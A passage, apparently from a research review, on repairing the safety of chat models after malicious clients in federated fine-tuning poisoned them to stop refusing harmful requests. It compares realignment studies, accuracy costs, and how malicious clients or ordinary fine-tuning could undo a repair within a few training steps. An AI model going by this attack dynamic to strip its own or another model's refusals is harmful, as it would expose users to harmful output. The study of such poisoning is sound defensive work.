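Li and colleagues tested realignment on chat models that already refused harmful requests. To simulate a repair by the server, they added three clients that trained on conversations designed to teach harmlessness. Only these clients took part in the last few rounds. The attack success rate fell below 10%, close to its level before the attack. The harm had persisted through the honest rounds after the attackers left, so the repair came from the safety training.

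The repair reduced the models' accuracy. The Llama 3.2 model lost up to 3% on medical questions, the task the federation was training for, and 20% on mathematics. Li and colleagues conclude that realignment may be unsuitable where task performance is critical. The loss on medical questions was modest, but the loss on mathematics would be a serious problem for a hospital that also used the model for calculations.

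The difference between the two studies may come from the repair data. Ye and colleagues included ordinary questions, while Li and colleagues used only harmlessness conversations. In Ye and colleagues' programming experiment, realignment raised the share of safe answers from 7.5% to 87.9%, and the model solved slightly more coding problems than before. But the studies also used different backbones, learning rates and tasks, and neither isolated the effect of including ordinary questions.

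### Whether a repair survives further training

A safety score taken immediately after realignment describes the model at that moment. Ye and colleagues repaired the model after the final round, and Li and colleagues ended their experiment with the repair, so neither team tested whether the repair would last through further normal federated training.

ASR also does not measure how firmly the model refuses. Suppose two repaired models refuse every test request, so both have an ASR of zero, but one has a refusal score of +0.5 and the other +5. If the next round lowers both refusal scores by 1, the first model answers while the second still refuses.

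Repairing a model so that it refuses firmly also restores the large gradients that harmful examples produce, so a malicious client may be able to undo the repair in the next round. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' experiment, six training steps removed most of Llama 2's refusals, and a malicious client may take 50 steps in that round.

Suppose a repair returns the parameter in the earlier one-parameter model to 0, where the model refuses, but one malicious client in 15 remains and the others do not affect refusals. The parameter rises to 0.03 after one round, a change that a test might miss, and to 0.16 after five. It continues towards 1, where the model no longer refuses. Repairing the model every five rounds would keep the parameter at or below 0.16, but each repair could reduce accuracy, and no experiment has measured the cumulative loss.

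Removing the malicious clients would not eliminate the risk, because honest training could also weaken a repair. In Guo and colleagues' ordinary LoRA runs, Llama 2's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5 and 43.6 over three harmless tasks.

Ye and colleagues recommend realignment as the last step before release, when no further federated rounds can undo it. Even then, a hospital that fine-tunes the released model on its own records can weaken its safety again. For a federation that keeps training, a more informative test would be to repair the model, resume normal rounds with and without a malicious client, and measure ASR and task accuracy after each round.
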